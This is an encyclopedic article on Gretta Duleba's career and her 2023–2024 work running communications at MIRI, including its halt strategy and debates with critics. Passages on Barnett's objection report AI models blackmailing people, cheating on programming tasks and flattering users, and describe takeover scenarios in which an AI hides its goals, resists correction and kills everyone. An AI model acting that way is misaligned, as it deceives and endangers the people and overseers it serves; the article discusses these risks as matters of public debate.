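# Gretta Duleba: career and work as communications manager of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

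## From Google and counseling to MIRI, up to October 2023

Gretta Duleba ran communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) from 2023 until the end of 2024, after careers as an engineering manager at Google and as a relationship counselor. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that smarter-than-human AI built with present methods would kill everyone. Duleba's job was to explain that claim, and why it leads MIRI to want a worldwide halt to AI development, to people outside the small circle that already knew the argument.

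Duleba (2026) wrote in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*, on LessWrong, the online forum Yudkowsky founded in 2009, that she managed MIRI's communications team for about a year and a half. She then supported Yudkowsky through the writing and launch of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. She left MIRI amicably near the beginning of 2026 and now works independently on alignment research, the technical work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

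### Two earlier careers

Duleba has published little about her working life before MIRI, and nearly all the available detail comes from her. The fullest statement about her time at Google is one sentence she wrote for *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team* (MIRI, 2023), published that October. In it, she describes herself as a former senior software engineering manager at Google who led large teams on Google Maps and on Google Analytics, the company's tool for measuring website traffic, before she switched careers to work as an independent relationship counselor. MIRI later repeated the sentence in the third person on its team page, so the page adds no independent confirmation.

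Her entry in the KAP Professionals directory, *Viridian Counseling, PLLC*, lists her practice in Washington State and her credentials as M.A., M.S. and LMFT (licensed marriage and family therapist). In it, she wrote that she had left software engineering and gone back to school to become a relationship therapist. The entry gives a start date of 15 January 2022, so she had made the change by then.

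She aimed the practice at people like her former colleagues. She addressed software professionals, others in technical fields, and their partners with the line "Relationship help for analytical minds". A session might include drawing a block diagram on a whiteboard to help a client "debug a relationship". She took a particular interest in clients stuck on hard decisions, and helped them slow down and look at one idea at a time until the larger picture became clear. Her later job at MIRI also involved breaking down a complicated and upsetting subject for people new to it, though Duleba doesn't make this comparison in these texts. In 2026 she wrote that, as a technical person, she had always been better suited to mathematical problems than to communications.

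None of these accounts gives the years she spent at Google, the size of her teams or the school where she retrained, and none mentions a job in journalism, public relations or politics. In the communications strategy she wrote for MIRI in May 2024, she acknowledged that the organization was relatively new to communications and policy and very likely making some mistakes.

### Why MIRI wanted a communications manager

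For most of its history, MIRI had little use for a communications manager. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its first aim, the opposite of its present one, was to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the problem now called alignment. From roughly 2006 to 2012 it worked mainly on building communities of people interested in existential risk and clear reasoning. In 2013 it shifted its focus to Agent Foundations, its mathematical research on what it would mean in theory for an artificial agent to reason and choose well. It began a second research program, with more engineering, in 2017.

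In December 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, reported that the program had largely failed, in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. They spent the next two years looking for a better plan. Malo Bourgon, then chief operating officer, later wrote that the two had lost hope in the research they had been most optimistic about and had found no new angle to replace it. He said both "wear their despair on their sleeve", which he thought had been rough on the staff because the two were MIRI's chief executive and founder.

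MIRI had also kept quiet on purpose. Answering questions under MIRI's October announcement, Duleba said colleagues had told her that the prevailing view had long been to avoid talking too much about how powerful AI could get, because the talk would excite other people and make them go faster. MIRI also kept some of its research secret. Mitchell Howe writes in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that Rob Bensinger had handled MIRI's public communication mostly alone since 2014.

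Two things changed in 2023, and they pushed in the same direction. OpenAI's models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected, which made them think that there was even less time for alignment research to succeed. Meanwhile the public and politicians turned out to be more willing to listen than MIRI had supposed. Yudkowsky gave a long interview to the podcast Bankless in February and published an article in TIME in March. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio issued public warnings. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, summed up the resulting position in 2024: growing pessimism that anyone would solve alignment in time, and more hope, "relatively speaking", in an agreement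 between governments to stop frontier AI development for a very long time. (Frontier AI means the most capable systems at a given moment.)

MIRI's leaders thought a policy campaign was more likely to succeed than any other plan they knew of, though they did not think it likely. They treated communications as a means to the policy goal, so the case for the change depends heavily on how much the public reaction of 2023 would influence governments. The early evidence on this was thin. It consisted of polls, a popular article and the experience of MIRI's own people in interviews, none of which shows that a government will accept the losses a halt would bring.

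When MIRI set out the new strategy at length in January 2024, one staff member attached a dissent, arguing that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. This person thought that technical arguments that could persuade government scientists and decision-makers inside AI companies were scarcer and more useful than philosophical arguments addressed to the public. MIRI kept doing research, and its board gave Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon separate budgets because they disagreed about which technical directions were most promising. But research was no longer the top priority, and MIRI now needed someone to run the work that had replaced it.

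### The TIME article and her recruitment

Duleba contributed to that work before MIRI employed her. Yudkowsky's TIME article, "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down", called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, the long computations that produce frontier models, with an international agreement to enforce it. In the sentence that drew the most attention, Yudkowsky wrote that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". According to Stewart, the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to some worried questions at a White House press briefing.

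In October a LessWrong reader asked MIRI what mistakes it had made in the past six months, then suggested the airstrike sentence as one. The reader saw the value of saying plainly what enforcement might require, but thought this phrasing had made the point easier to attack and turn into a meme. "I'm comfortable calling that a mistake," Duleba replied. She said that she and the others had not foreseen how people would take the sentence, and would probably have reworked it to be clearer if they had. She added that she was not yet a MIRI employee at the time but had helped edit the draft, so the fault was at least as much hers as anyone's.

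Duleba regretted the article's wording and the failure to predict how it would be received. Yudkowsky had already added clarifying notes to the LessWrong copy. She did not take back the underlying idea, that a ban on dangerous training runs must be backed by force if a state or company refuses to comply, so her answer does not satisfy critics who object to the threat itself. Still, she had just taken charge of MIRI's communications, and she was directly admitting a fault in the article that had done most to bring MIRI to public notice.

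It is less clear how she came to edit the draft. Bourgon wrote in the same discussion that he had approached her about starting to help with communications at MIRI, and that "it wasn't Eliezer's idea". He gave no date, so he may have approached her before or after the TIME draft. He could have done so at either time, since he had begun a trial run as head of the organization in February 2023.

Sources suggest different start dates for Duleba at MIRI. According to Howe, she worked there full-time from September 2023. In her May 2024 strategy post for MIRI, Duleba wrote that she had arrived as communications manager "a year ago", which would mean about May 2023. She later said she had been in charge of the team for a year and a half, which would mean mid-2023 if counted back from the end of 2024. Most likely, she took up the role part-time in the late spring or summer and went full-time in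 September, which would also explain why Howe specified "full-time". This inference is not very strong, because "a year ago" may be approximate, and the fifteen or sixteen months from September 2023 to the end of 2024 could be rounded up to a year and a half.

### The October 2023 announcement

MIRI did not announce these changes until October, though Bourgon had formally become chief executive in June, and it acknowledged that the announcement was somewhat overdue. Duleba appears to have written the announcement, which refers to her as "I (Gretta)" and includes thanks to Bensinger and Bourgon for their help with the writing and editing. One reader complained that it looked and read "very corporate". Bourgon replied that short updates about team changes can be a little dry.

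It announced a new division of labor among MIRI's leaders. Soares, who had been executive director, became president and kept a central role in setting strategy. Yudkowsky became chair of the board, a title meant to reflect the influence his views already had. Alex Vermeer replaced Bourgon as chief operating officer, and Jimmy Rintjema became chief financial officer. MIRI also made two senior hires from outside to manage its main areas of work, Lisa Thiergart for research and Duleba for communications.

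Her job was to lead the communications team and, with Bensinger, Colm Ó Riain, Soares, Yudkowsky and others, to create "succinct, effective ways of explaining" the extreme risks of smarter-than-human AI and what MIRI thinks the world should do about them. Howe counts two people on the team at the start of 2024, Duleba and Bensinger. In October 2023, Duleba said she expected to hire fairly soon but had not yet posted any openings. MIRI could afford to hire, as it then had reserves of about $20 million, boosted by large cryptocurrency donations in 2021.

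In the discussion under MIRI's announcement, during her first months in the job, Duleba said she did not expect it to include much lobbying. MIRI is a 501(c)(3) organization, the American tax status for charities, so the law limits how much of its budget it can spend on influencing legislation. She pointed out that salaried staff time counts toward the limit. A reader suggested that MIRI start a policy division, or a sister organization under different tax rules. Duleba thought a division unlikely and preferred to give technical advice to groups that advocated directly, such as the Center for AI Policy. The same reader wanted MIRI to criticize weak policy proposals, as it had long done with weak alignment proposals. She agreed that it could do more of this, but leaned toward describing what would be almost good enough.

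She was much bolder about the public. She wrote that many people who understood the danger had kept it from friends and family because they expected dismissal or did not want to frighten anyone, and added, "I think it's time to freak them out." Seven months of media appearances and polling had persuaded her that ordinary people were far more receptive than MIRI had assumed. MIRI had based its expectations on people in technology, who tended to dismiss the arguments, whereas anyone could now try GPT-4 and see what it did. She hoped public demand would lead to laws limiting the training of frontier systems and the sale of the high-end chips they need.

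Another reader asked why MIRI treated communications as so separate from research. Duleba answered that what MIRI needed to explain was nowhere near the research frontier. Reporters often asked why people could not unplug a dangerous AI, and nobody needs a research background to answer that. Her team had collected the couple of dozen questions the press and the public asked most often, and most were at about that level. She admitted that MIRI had also explained its own research poorly in the past, partly out of deliberate secrecy and partly because the research is hard to explain. She wanted to improve that too, but it was not her highest priority.

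A reader's first question to her was what the most important messages were for the public and for policymakers. She wrote that she and her colleagues were still working on the messaging, and that a proper reply would need its own post, which might not come soon. MIRI published her communications strategy seven months later.

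## The communications strategy she wrote, and the objections to it

Duleba had already stated most of the strategy's premises, such as the public's readiness to listen and the simplicity of most reporters' questions, in the discussion under MIRI's October 2023 announcement. A reader there called MIRI's move away from its old policy of silence a big shift, having once declined to help with a popular book on AI safety for fear of speeding up AI development. Duleba replied that many of her colleagues now believed AI development had absorbed so much energy and attention that keeping quiet could no longer help. The reader also doubted that public opinion would count for much against AI's military value, just as it might not have stopped nuclear weapons in the 1940s and 1950s. Duleba did not address this second objection.

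### A halt, and an off-switch until then

MIRI published the strategy under her name on 29 May 2024. It aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Duleba wrote that nothing less would stop misaligned smarter-than-human systems from destroying humanity. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI had said the halt should last until human understanding of such systems had changed drastically and people could keep them away from malicious or careless actors. Duleba added in a footnote that never building them would be tragic. She still held this view in 2026, after leaving MIRI, when she wrote that nobody there wanted to halt AI research forever, so the world would still need a technical solution to alignment.

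She asked for so much because politicians build coalitions by compromising, and she expected compromise to weaken a bill meant to keep humanity alive until it was useless. She thought policymakers would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they themselves understood that building these systems would kill everyone, "including their children".

That would take time, so MIRI also made what Duleba called a less dramatic request. It asked governments and AI companies to install an "off-switch" that would let them shut everything down if they later decided to. Duleba meant international rules and controls on computing power strong enough to halt any dangerous AI development, and procedures for using them quickly. A government could agree to this without accepting MIRI's prediction, so it was much easier to ask for than the halt itself.

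One commenter, just back from a meeting of the United Nations' AI advisory body, said its interim report now recommended off-switches among other emergency measures, though the rest of the report assumed that AI would not be a big deal any time soon. Another thought the idea addressed only some of the danger. They expected the first harms from large companies to be subtle, such as gradual manipulation of users, and slow enough for a company to apologize and release a corrected model before any government acted. They thought the first obvious catastrophes were more likely to come from criminals or hobbyists running freely downloadable models on their own computers, where no government can switch them off. Duleba's definition covers the development of new systems anywhere, not just an alarm at one data center, but it would not stop a dangerous model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

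### What a pause would gain

A commenter on MIRI's strategy post argued that even a full pause would at most double the time left, and asked what Yudkowsky and Soares hoped to do with the extra time that they could not do otherwise. The commenter reasoned that a typical pause would ban only training runs larger than the largest so far. But algorithms were improving at least as fast as computing power was growing, and researchers find those improvements mostly through small test runs, which the ban would still allow. If at least half of all progress comes from algorithms, freezing the size of training runs would cut the speed of progress by half at most.

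Duleba replied that she was speaking for neither of them. She wrote that the point about algorithms only made it more important for powerful people to understand the problem, since they could then write rules that adapt, or change the rules as conditions changed. She also said that Yudkowsky had more hope for political solutions than a few years earlier but, as far as she knew, did not expect them to work, and she called MIRI's policy proposals "an incredible longshot." She added that a little extra time might be enough to get some form of human cognitive enhancement working, so that smarter people could make faster progress on alignment.

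Only her first answer addresses the commenter's arithmetic, and it leaves future lawmakers to find a rule that works for algorithms. One reader proposed closing the AI companies, paying researchers to leave the field and banning the exchange of technical knowledge about machine learning, and admitted that this sounded awful. Another thought a legal ceiling on AI capabilities might be enough, because it would remove much of the commercial reason to improve algorithms. Her third answer depends on enhancement arriving before the extra time runs out, and she gave no estimate of how long enhancement would take. Another reader pointed out that speeding up enhancement might work as well as slowing AI down, because what matters is their relative speed.

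A reader also thought the strategy itself should have stated its long odds, because a long shot looks very different from a plan expected to succeed at least in part. Duleba called this reasonable. She said MIRI had stated the odds clearly in a January update, which she had linked to, but that perhaps she should have repeated them. "For clarity: we mostly just expect to die," she wrote, adding that they would keep trying to avoid that while they could see any viable path.

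### Audiences

Duleba put policymakers and their staff first because only they can enact a halt. But reaching them directly is expensive, and some lack the background to check MIRI's claims, so MIRI also needed to convince some of their advisers. She was most hopeful about advisers who think carefully about risk, particularly those with experience in national security. She did not expect to win over a large majority of the people governments recognize as AI experts, or think she had to. The general public mattered because elected officials want to please voters. Even if MIRI's measures were not widely popular, she thought it helped to have them in the "Overton window", the range of policies that people consider open to serious discussion.

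Most of the material for these groups would be introductory. She also wanted to keep talking to deeply technical readers, who were MIRI's strongest advocates and the least likely to be swayed by a charismatic campaign against it. Only they could hold MIRI's arguments to a high standard, and she described talking to them as "putting ourselves on trial".

One commenter asked how any of this would reach national security officials. The commenter worried that MIRI might produce excellent material that nobody important read, or address the concerns of libertarians and AI company employees in the San Francisco Bay Area while officials in Washington were having different conversations. Duleba left questions about direct work with policymakers to Lisa Thiergart's team. She said her own team's job was to write persuasive material using only valid arguments, and that the team was recruiting test readers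 from the groups it wanted to reach. Other people would handle most of the delivery, and she declined to give more details when pressed. Asked how she would measure success, she said the only metric that really mattered was "do we survive", but that she would also like to hear from allies that MIRI's materials had been useful in their policy conversations. This is a sensible test, but it leaves people outside her team to do the hardest part, which is getting busy officials to read the material at all.

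### Blunt speech

Since Duleba joined MIRI, several people had told her to be more diplomatic, stay within the Overton window, build up credibility and avoid risking it by seeming strange. She thought they meant well but rejected the advice, because MIRI wanted to "shatter" the window rather than shift it.

She gave three reasons. Many organizations were already taking the diplomatic approach, and many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI but said something weaker in public, so there was room for someone to be candid. Audiences were also numb to ordinary political speech and could tell when someone was manipulating them. Her most important reason was that the measures MIRI wanted were so drastic that only the full message would persuade anyone to adopt them.

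She named no organizations, so nobody can check what their staff say in private. The commenter who asked about national security officials supported her on the gap, having found that many American policymakers had heard that AI might help make biological weapons but had never heard a clear argument about AI systems taking control. Her third reason depends on MIRI's wider view that only a worldwide halt can prevent extinction. If that view is right, losing goodwill through bluntness matters much less than it would if a modest law would do some good.

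Duleba accepted that people might take MIRI less seriously or stop inviting it in the short term. Another reader pointed out that bluntness could also cause a backlash or turn AI risk into a partisan issue. Someone replying on MIRI's behalf argued that patient coalition-building suits some problems and not others, and that AI risk requires several countries to act faster than they ever have. They also noted that the issue was not yet very partisan. The reader took this as a reason for more caution, since there was more to lose. A later commenter added that a single government refusing to cooperate could defeat a worldwide halt, so MIRI should focus less on making supporters more afraid and more on making sure nobody is firmly opposed. MIRI has particular reason to take this seriously, because its plan needs the agreement of nearly every country able to build frontier AI.

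A long argument over the phrase "kill everyone" bore more directly on the strategy's promise of candor. A commenter named Ryan thought that an AI takeover would be terrible but would probably not kill literally every human. He argued that keeping people alive might take less than a millionth of an AI's resources, and that the AI might care about them slightly or have trade-like reasons to spare them. He later estimated a 20% chance of extinction, assuming a misaligned AI had gained full control, and a 50% chance that more than a billion people would die or suffer something as bad. Yudkowsky and Soares had themselves mentioned that an AI might store people's brain scans and sell them to aliens. Ryan argued that if MIRI's whole approach was to say what it believed, it should either defend the claim properly or change it.

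He suggested that MIRI could say instead that AIs might violently take over the world. Duleba thought this sounded like the *Terminator* films, in which plucky humans band together and win, whereas she wanted to convey a total loss of control. She did not think AIs would keep humans physically alive, since they would almost certainly have better ways to achieve their goals. She might discuss the stranger possibilities in longer documents, but detailing them did not seem to her "a useful way to spend weirdness points".

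Another commenter criticized her use of that phrase, because in the strategy post she had dismissed the advice to ration such points. The commenter also said that she had not answered Ryan's argument, which was that an AI might care enough about people to spare them. She had instead answered a claim that people would be useful to it. Both criticisms seem fair. The more serious charge, that she was hiding what she believed, is weaker. She said she found survival implausible, and a MIRI colleague wrote in support that they would not be comfortable with "kill everyone" if they thought AI was likely to leave a few people biologically alive.

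### Rock and wave content

Duleba divided the content her team planned to make into two kinds. "Rock" content, such as a website, a blog article or a book, should stay useful for years. "Wave" content responds to the news and soon disappears, as most interviews and social media posts do. She made up the metaphor herself. When a reader pointed out that the usual term for durable material is "evergreen", she replied that she had been having stress dreams for months about drowning in the tidal wave of the news cycle, and needed a word that went with "wave".

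The two kinds work together. For example, someone who has never thought about extinction from AI hears a MIRI guest on a talk show and looks the organization up. The website or a book gives them the full argument. If it persuades them, they subscribe to the newsletter or follow MIRI on social media, where regular posts remind them of the subject. Duleba called these tactics standard. She found the map useful because it showed where MIRI might be losing people, such as curious viewers who arrive at a website written for researchers.

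Duleba saw work to do almost everywhere and chose to start with rock content, which would stay useful longest. MIRI was exploring three products: a new website that would make the basic case to newcomers and establish MIRI's credibility, "a short, powerful book for general audiences", and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would have to leave out. MIRI was still giving interviews and writing opinion pieces, and she wanted to expand into video and possibly film. She found it hard to measure which channels worked, so she kept using all of them.

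This choice left MIRI slow to respond to events. A reader who asked whether it had a statement on the recent controversies at OpenAI was told that Rob Bensinger had tweeted about them, that MIRI was still weak on wave content, and that its newest hires preferred durable work. The strategy relied on wave content to bring in newcomers, so this weakness affected its first step.

Duleba also said her team would not organize protests or try to raise Yudkowsky's profile. Organizing protests did not suit the team's strengths, and others were already doing it well, though some staff took part as individuals. MIRI already had more demands on Yudkowsky's time and energy than he could meet, and she wanted other people to represent it in public. She asked sympathetic readers to talk about the danger with friends and family, find out where those people got stuck, and tell MIRI what happened.

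The team also would not build demonstrations of frightening AI capabilities. She again thought others were better placed to do it, but her deeper reason was that the capabilities that worried MIRI most "can't really be shown in a demo". By the time anyone could show them, she wrote, it would be too late. If she is right, MIRI has to persuade governments to act before anyone can demonstrate those capabilities.

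### Barnett's objection

Matthew Barnett, who also forecasts AI progress, objected to this in the discussion under MIRI's post. He praised the strategy's honesty and replied just as frankly. Several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of doom this century above 80% without a global pause, whereas he put it below 20%. He found their arguments informal and heavy with analogy. As he understood their case, someone builds an AI that has its own long-term goals and can hide them. The AI rapidly improves itself until nothing can stop it, then kills everyone because its goals have almost no connection to what its makers tried to instill. Barnett thought that anyone confident in such a story should be able to use it to predict something new about the years before the disaster that others could check. He knew of no major prediction of this kind that MIRI had got right in twenty years.

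Other readers gave the fullest answers, and some defended Yudkowsky's claim that end points can be easier to predict than the path to them. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly have decayed after an hour. Similarly, a strong chess program will beat a human even though nobody can predict its moves. Barnett replied that physics gives good reasons to expect a particular end state, and he had seen no comparable reason for AI. The chess example also assumes a contest between two sides in which the AI wants to win. Another reader partly agreed with him, pointing out that an astronomer who knows an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where it will appear beforehand, even without knowing its color.

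Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster whose views are close to MIRI's but less extreme, thought Barnett was misusing the idea of falsifiability. He argued that if MIRI's theory and its more optimistic rivals predict the same things until it is too late to act, the lack of a test is as much a problem for the rivals as for MIRI. People can still prefer one theory, but they need other grounds for it. Kokotajlo thought it was fair to ask whether MIRI avoided specific predictions, as a fortune-teller would. He thought MIRI was better in this respect than the average intellectual, though not the best, and that he and Barnett both had more concrete forecasting records than Yudkowsky.

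Another commenter explained why a true warning might be impossible to test in advance. Suppose that almost any goal, pursued by a powerful enough AI, leads to human extinction. Researchers could try to check this in a simulation, but a simulated world simple enough to study would also have simple safeguards, such as a formula that detects when the simulated humans die and penalizes the AI. The real world has no such formula, so a safe result in the simulation would be weak evidence of safety in the real world. The commenter added that this argument is no reason to believe the warning, but that the warning's untestability shouldn't be held against it.

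These replies weaken Barnett's objection to the theory more than his objection to MIRI's confidence. A claim that nobody can test yet may still be true, but the lack of a test does not by itself justify a risk estimate above 80%.

A former MIRI employee asked Barnett why a risk of nearly 20% did not make him want a halt. He answered that AI would probably give people alive today much longer and richer lives, and that a pause would barely reduce the danger. He expected humans to hand control to AIs gradually and the main problems to arise long afterwards, and he thought no amount of earlier research could solve them. He also argued that a global pause would concentrate political power, which might make things worse. His dispute with Duleba was therefore partly about how much harm a halt would do, which better evidence about extinction would not settle.

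Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) returned to the argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. They wrote it for the website of Mechanize, an AI company, and began by noting that their critics say their work will destroy the world. Yudkowsky and Soares had listed cases of AI models blackmailing people, cheating on programming tasks and flattering users, and took them as signs of alien motives. Barnett and his co-authors replied that all of this behavior is recognizably human, and rare. They also rejected the book's comparison between training an AI and evolution, arguing that evolution can shape behavior only through genes, which hold nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They therefore expected AIs to turn out much closer to what their makers intend.

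Replying on LessWrong in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, the commenter S.K. described Yudkowsky's love of metaphor as an unfortunate quirk that makes his arguments less well received but no less relevant to reality. Duleba's planned online reference could have helped with this kind of problem, but more explanation would not supply the tests Barnett wanted.

The most important disagreement is about whether people will get a second chance if alignment fails. Yudkowsky and Soares think that alignment methods must work on the first AI able to kill everyone, because nobody will survive to correct a failure. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AIs can resist control in some situations, much as no one can simply switch off Microsoft, but cannot take over the world. They expect developers to use that period to find and fix problems, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and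 GPT-5. But those models could not stop OpenAI from correcting them, so their improvement is good evidence that developers can fix an AI they control, and much weaker evidence that they could fix one able to defeat them.

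## Building and running the team in 2024

At the start of 2024, MIRI's communications team consisted of Duleba and Rob Bensinger. Hiring took up much of Duleba's time in the first months of the year, and in her May strategy she named staffing as the main constraint on her plans.

### Hiring

On 21 February, Duleba (2024) advertised in *Job Listing* for a managing editor and one or more writers. She was the hiring manager and accepted applications until 13 March. A reader with little writing to show asked what the job would involve. She answered that writers would mainly explain why it is "a terrible idea" to create a being that is more intelligent than people and has different goals, and then answer the follow-up questions that MIRI gets over and over.

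Harlan Stewart joined that same month as a communications generalist. He had taught mathematics and programming and done research at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI is likely to develop. Joe Rogero and Mitchell Howe joined as writers in late April. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* introduced them. Rogero was a former reliability engineer with experience in technical writing and risk assessment. According to MIRI's staff page *Joe Rogero*, he had also been a teaching fellow on an AI safety course run by BlueDot Impact, a training organization. Howe had taught high school English for nineteen years. He had donated to MIRI's predecessor and volunteered for it before his first teaching job, but he "almost looked away" when he saw the advertisement.

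Duleba wanted people who communicated extremely well, used only valid arguments and shared MIRI's outlook. Many candidates had one or two of these qualities, but very few had all three, which she thought the first hires needed. Once the team was bigger, she hoped to hire people who wrote and argued well and teach them MIRI's view. She thought it was easier to explain the danger from AI to a good writer than to teach good writing to someone who already believed in the danger. Her first three hires could not test this idea, because Stewart had worked in AI research, Rogero had taught AI safety, and Howe had supported MIRI since before his teaching career.

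Her standards slowed hiring. In the discussion under MIRI's strategy post at the end of May, Duleba said that hiring had been extremely labor-intensive, that Rogero and Howe had gone full-time only that week, and that the team had not "kicked into gear yet". The full team of five therefore had about seven months to work in 2024, and Duleba stepped back from managing it before the year ended.

None of the three joined as managing editor, and Duleba wrote in May that MIRI might promote someone into the post. She also wanted more writers, another generalist to run projects, and a specialist in social media and multimedia, but Howe names no further outside hire in his recap of the year. Nearly two years after her first advertisement, *MIRI Comms is hiring* (MIRI, 2025) listed vacancies that included a managing editor, a staff writer and a social media manager.

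### The press office and the search for a spokesperson

Duleba and Stewart ran MIRI's press office, which arranged interviews and answered requests for information. Much of this work was invisible to the public. Some journalists only wanted background for an article, and documentary makers wanted early advice or filmed conversations with MIRI's spokespeople for films that might come out in 2025.

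In May Duleba said MIRI was turning down most press inquiries and that she wanted it to be able to handle many more by the end of the year. Howe later reported that demand had fallen somewhat since 2023, when the media had wanted more MIRI guests, especially Yudkowsky, than it could supply. He doesn't say how many requests MIRI accepted or refused. The press office may have met Duleba's goal, or falling demand may have eased the problem instead.

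MIRI made less progress in finding new people to speak on camera. Duleba had written that it might invest heavily in a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky if it could find the right one. Almost a year later, Howe still called the role "especially tough" to fill. The three media appearances he chose as highlights of 2024 were all Yudkowsky's: a panel discussion in June, *PBS News Hour* in August, and a long podcast conversation with the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram in November. Wolfram said at the end that he was not yet convinced AI would cause extinction, but that he could be.

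MIRI could send Bourgon to policy meetings instead of Yudkowsky. Bourgon had been one of sixteen people invited to a US Senate forum on AI risk in December 2023. But for broadcast interviews MIRI still depended on Yudkowsky, whose time and energy Duleba had most wanted to save.

Stewart also revived MIRI's newsletter in April, after a gap of almost two years. In May Duleba described it as monthly and as the main thing the team had published so far. By the following April, Howe was calling it "(usually) quarterly". Stewart wrote more often for MIRI's staff, producing a roughly twice-weekly digest of AI news that he later shared with allied organizations.

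### The disagreement about readers

By the spring of 2024 Duleba had concluded that a disagreement inside MIRI was a major obstacle to publishing. The staff agreed about the danger and the need for a worldwide halt, but they differed more than Howe had expected in their audience models, meaning their beliefs about what a given group of readers knows, doubts and finds convincing.

MIRI's senior people had spent years arguing with clever people, especially in their own circles, and knew the many ways such people misread MIRI's arguments. The new writers had taught difficult ideas to more general audiences, who might struggle to follow a technical argument at all. Writers in each group often doubted that the other's approach would work. This could stall a draft, because a paragraph that answers an objection common among programmers may confuse a newcomer who would never have thought of it.

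Staff and senior leaders discussed these differences throughout the year and held many of their most productive sessions at a communications retreat in August. The retreat was also meant to bring the team closer, and Howe calls it a highlight of the year. The discussions settled some of the differences. In the following months, the team adjusted its audience models and priorities again after talking with advisers and with policy insiders in Washington, though Howe does not say what changed.

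Rogero experimented with services for testing messages quickly. Duleba first collected her colleagues' views on how MIRI's argument fits together and how people respond to it, and combined them into a single account. She then tried to check that account in long conversations with people who knew varying amounts about the AI problem. Howe says Duleba validated her colleagues' insights "with some success". Her work also prompted some of her colleagues to hold similar conversations with people they knew.

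This was a sensible way to approach the dispute. People who disagree about what a newcomer thinks can ask one, and a long conversation can reveal exactly where someone stops following the argument, which a poll usually cannot. But Howe does not say how many people Duleba talked to, how she chose them, or which of MIRI's beliefs about readers turned out to be wrong, and MIRI does not appear to have published any results. People willing to have a long conversation about extinction with a MIRI manager are also likely to be more patient than a busy congressional aide. Howe describes the findings as new hypotheses that still need testing, and says MIRI was looking for other organizations to help test them. The conversations could give the staff a shared picture of readers to debate, but not an estimate of how many readers a particular version of the argument would persuade.

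### The website

Uncertainty about readers also made it harder to write the new website, one of the durable "rock" products Duleba had prioritized. MIRI's existing site was out of date and did not suit its new purpose. The overhaul ran into difficulties with web developers and changes of strategy partway through, but Howe says the text was the biggest challenge. The writers had to explain sometimes technical ideas with upsetting implications to people who were less technical and less familiar with the subject than MIRI's usual readers. They made many false starts trying to be approachable without losing precision.

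MIRI missed its planned 2024 launch dates for its new main website. Its technical governance team, which researches how governments could regulate and halt AI development, launched its own website first. MIRI announced that site in its newsletter of 6 February 2025 and did not mention a new main one. On 3 April Howe wrote that the main site had quietly gone live several weeks earlier, so it probably launched in February or March. It had a plain-language explanation of the AI problem and a shorter briefing, and the team was still adding to it and revising it using early visitors' comments. Duleba had hoped for strong and growing engagement with the site during 2024, but there was none to measure because the site had not launched.

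### Writing in "hard mode"

*Communications in Hard Mode* (Howe, 2024) gave the fullest explanation of why the writing went so slowly. Howe, who had left his classroom about six months earlier, described the rules he and his colleagues followed. They said only what they believed, labeled their guesses as guesses, and searched their own drafts for weak arguments. They tried to sound exactly as alarmed as the situation warranted. If they called for an international halt that might last decades, it was because they thought nothing less would work, not as a negotiating tactic. They avoided lines written to win applause and phrasing that might provoke partisan feelings.

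A colleague can send a draft back for breaking any of these rules. "Our bar is so high we struggle to get over it," Howe said. He had been used to being the most careful thinker in the room, and he found it an adjustment to work in what he called "an actually careful room".

The team feared that lively writing would make readers look for hidden motives, because they are used to seeing it in marketing and might assume that MIRI was trying to charm them or sell them something. Dense and precise writing avoids that suspicion, but many of the people Duleba wanted to reach would not read it. Howe told a commenter that MIRI was still debating how much human warmth to allow. He suspected that the team could state the facts without it but would need it to get people to act. He thought empathy could help reduce apathy, as it does for good teachers and, he imagined, for relationship counselors. His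 team had experience in both professions.

One reader agreed with Howe about moving slowly to protect MIRI's credibility, but thought MIRI was damaging that credibility by sounding too certain. The reader objected to the claim "if we build it we all die", arguing that experts disagree widely about how hard alignment is, and that near-certainty lets opponents mock MIRI as foolish or dishonest without addressing the danger. The reader preferred to say that alignment might be very difficult, and that nobody should build systems smarter than humans without a very sound case that they are safe. The reader thought even a 50% chance of everyone dying would alarm most people enough.

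A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that the claim does not require alignment to be hard. Even if alignment were fairly easy, everyone could still die if companies built superintelligence before anyone had done the work. The employee thought this likely because far fewer resources go into alignment than into making AI more capable, and said the claim would be false only if AI systems were aligned by default. The reader answered that easy alignment would also make it false, because the companies would do some of the work in the little time left. The employee replied that this assumed the companies would change their attitude, and that by default alignment was advancing much more slowly than AI capabilities.

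They also disagreed about whose opinion MIRI should present. The employee said that MIRI speaks for itself and has never claimed to represent a scientific consensus, and that "we're really not sure" would be dishonest coming from an organization whose leaders are sure. The reader wanted MIRI to mention the range of expert opinion beside its own, which would not require it to lie. The reader argued that this would make MIRI more credible, because people tend to think its beliefs come from Yudkowsky alone. The employee did not object to citing experts who put the risk lower, but doubted that appeals to consensus would help MIRI much, since nearly everyone in policy already makes them.

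The reader later admitted they had probably exaggerated how certain MIRI sounds. The employee's reply defends MIRI's honesty well, but it does not show that MIRI's leaders are right to be so confident. Following Howe's rules would not show this either, because a sincerely overconfident writer can follow all of them.

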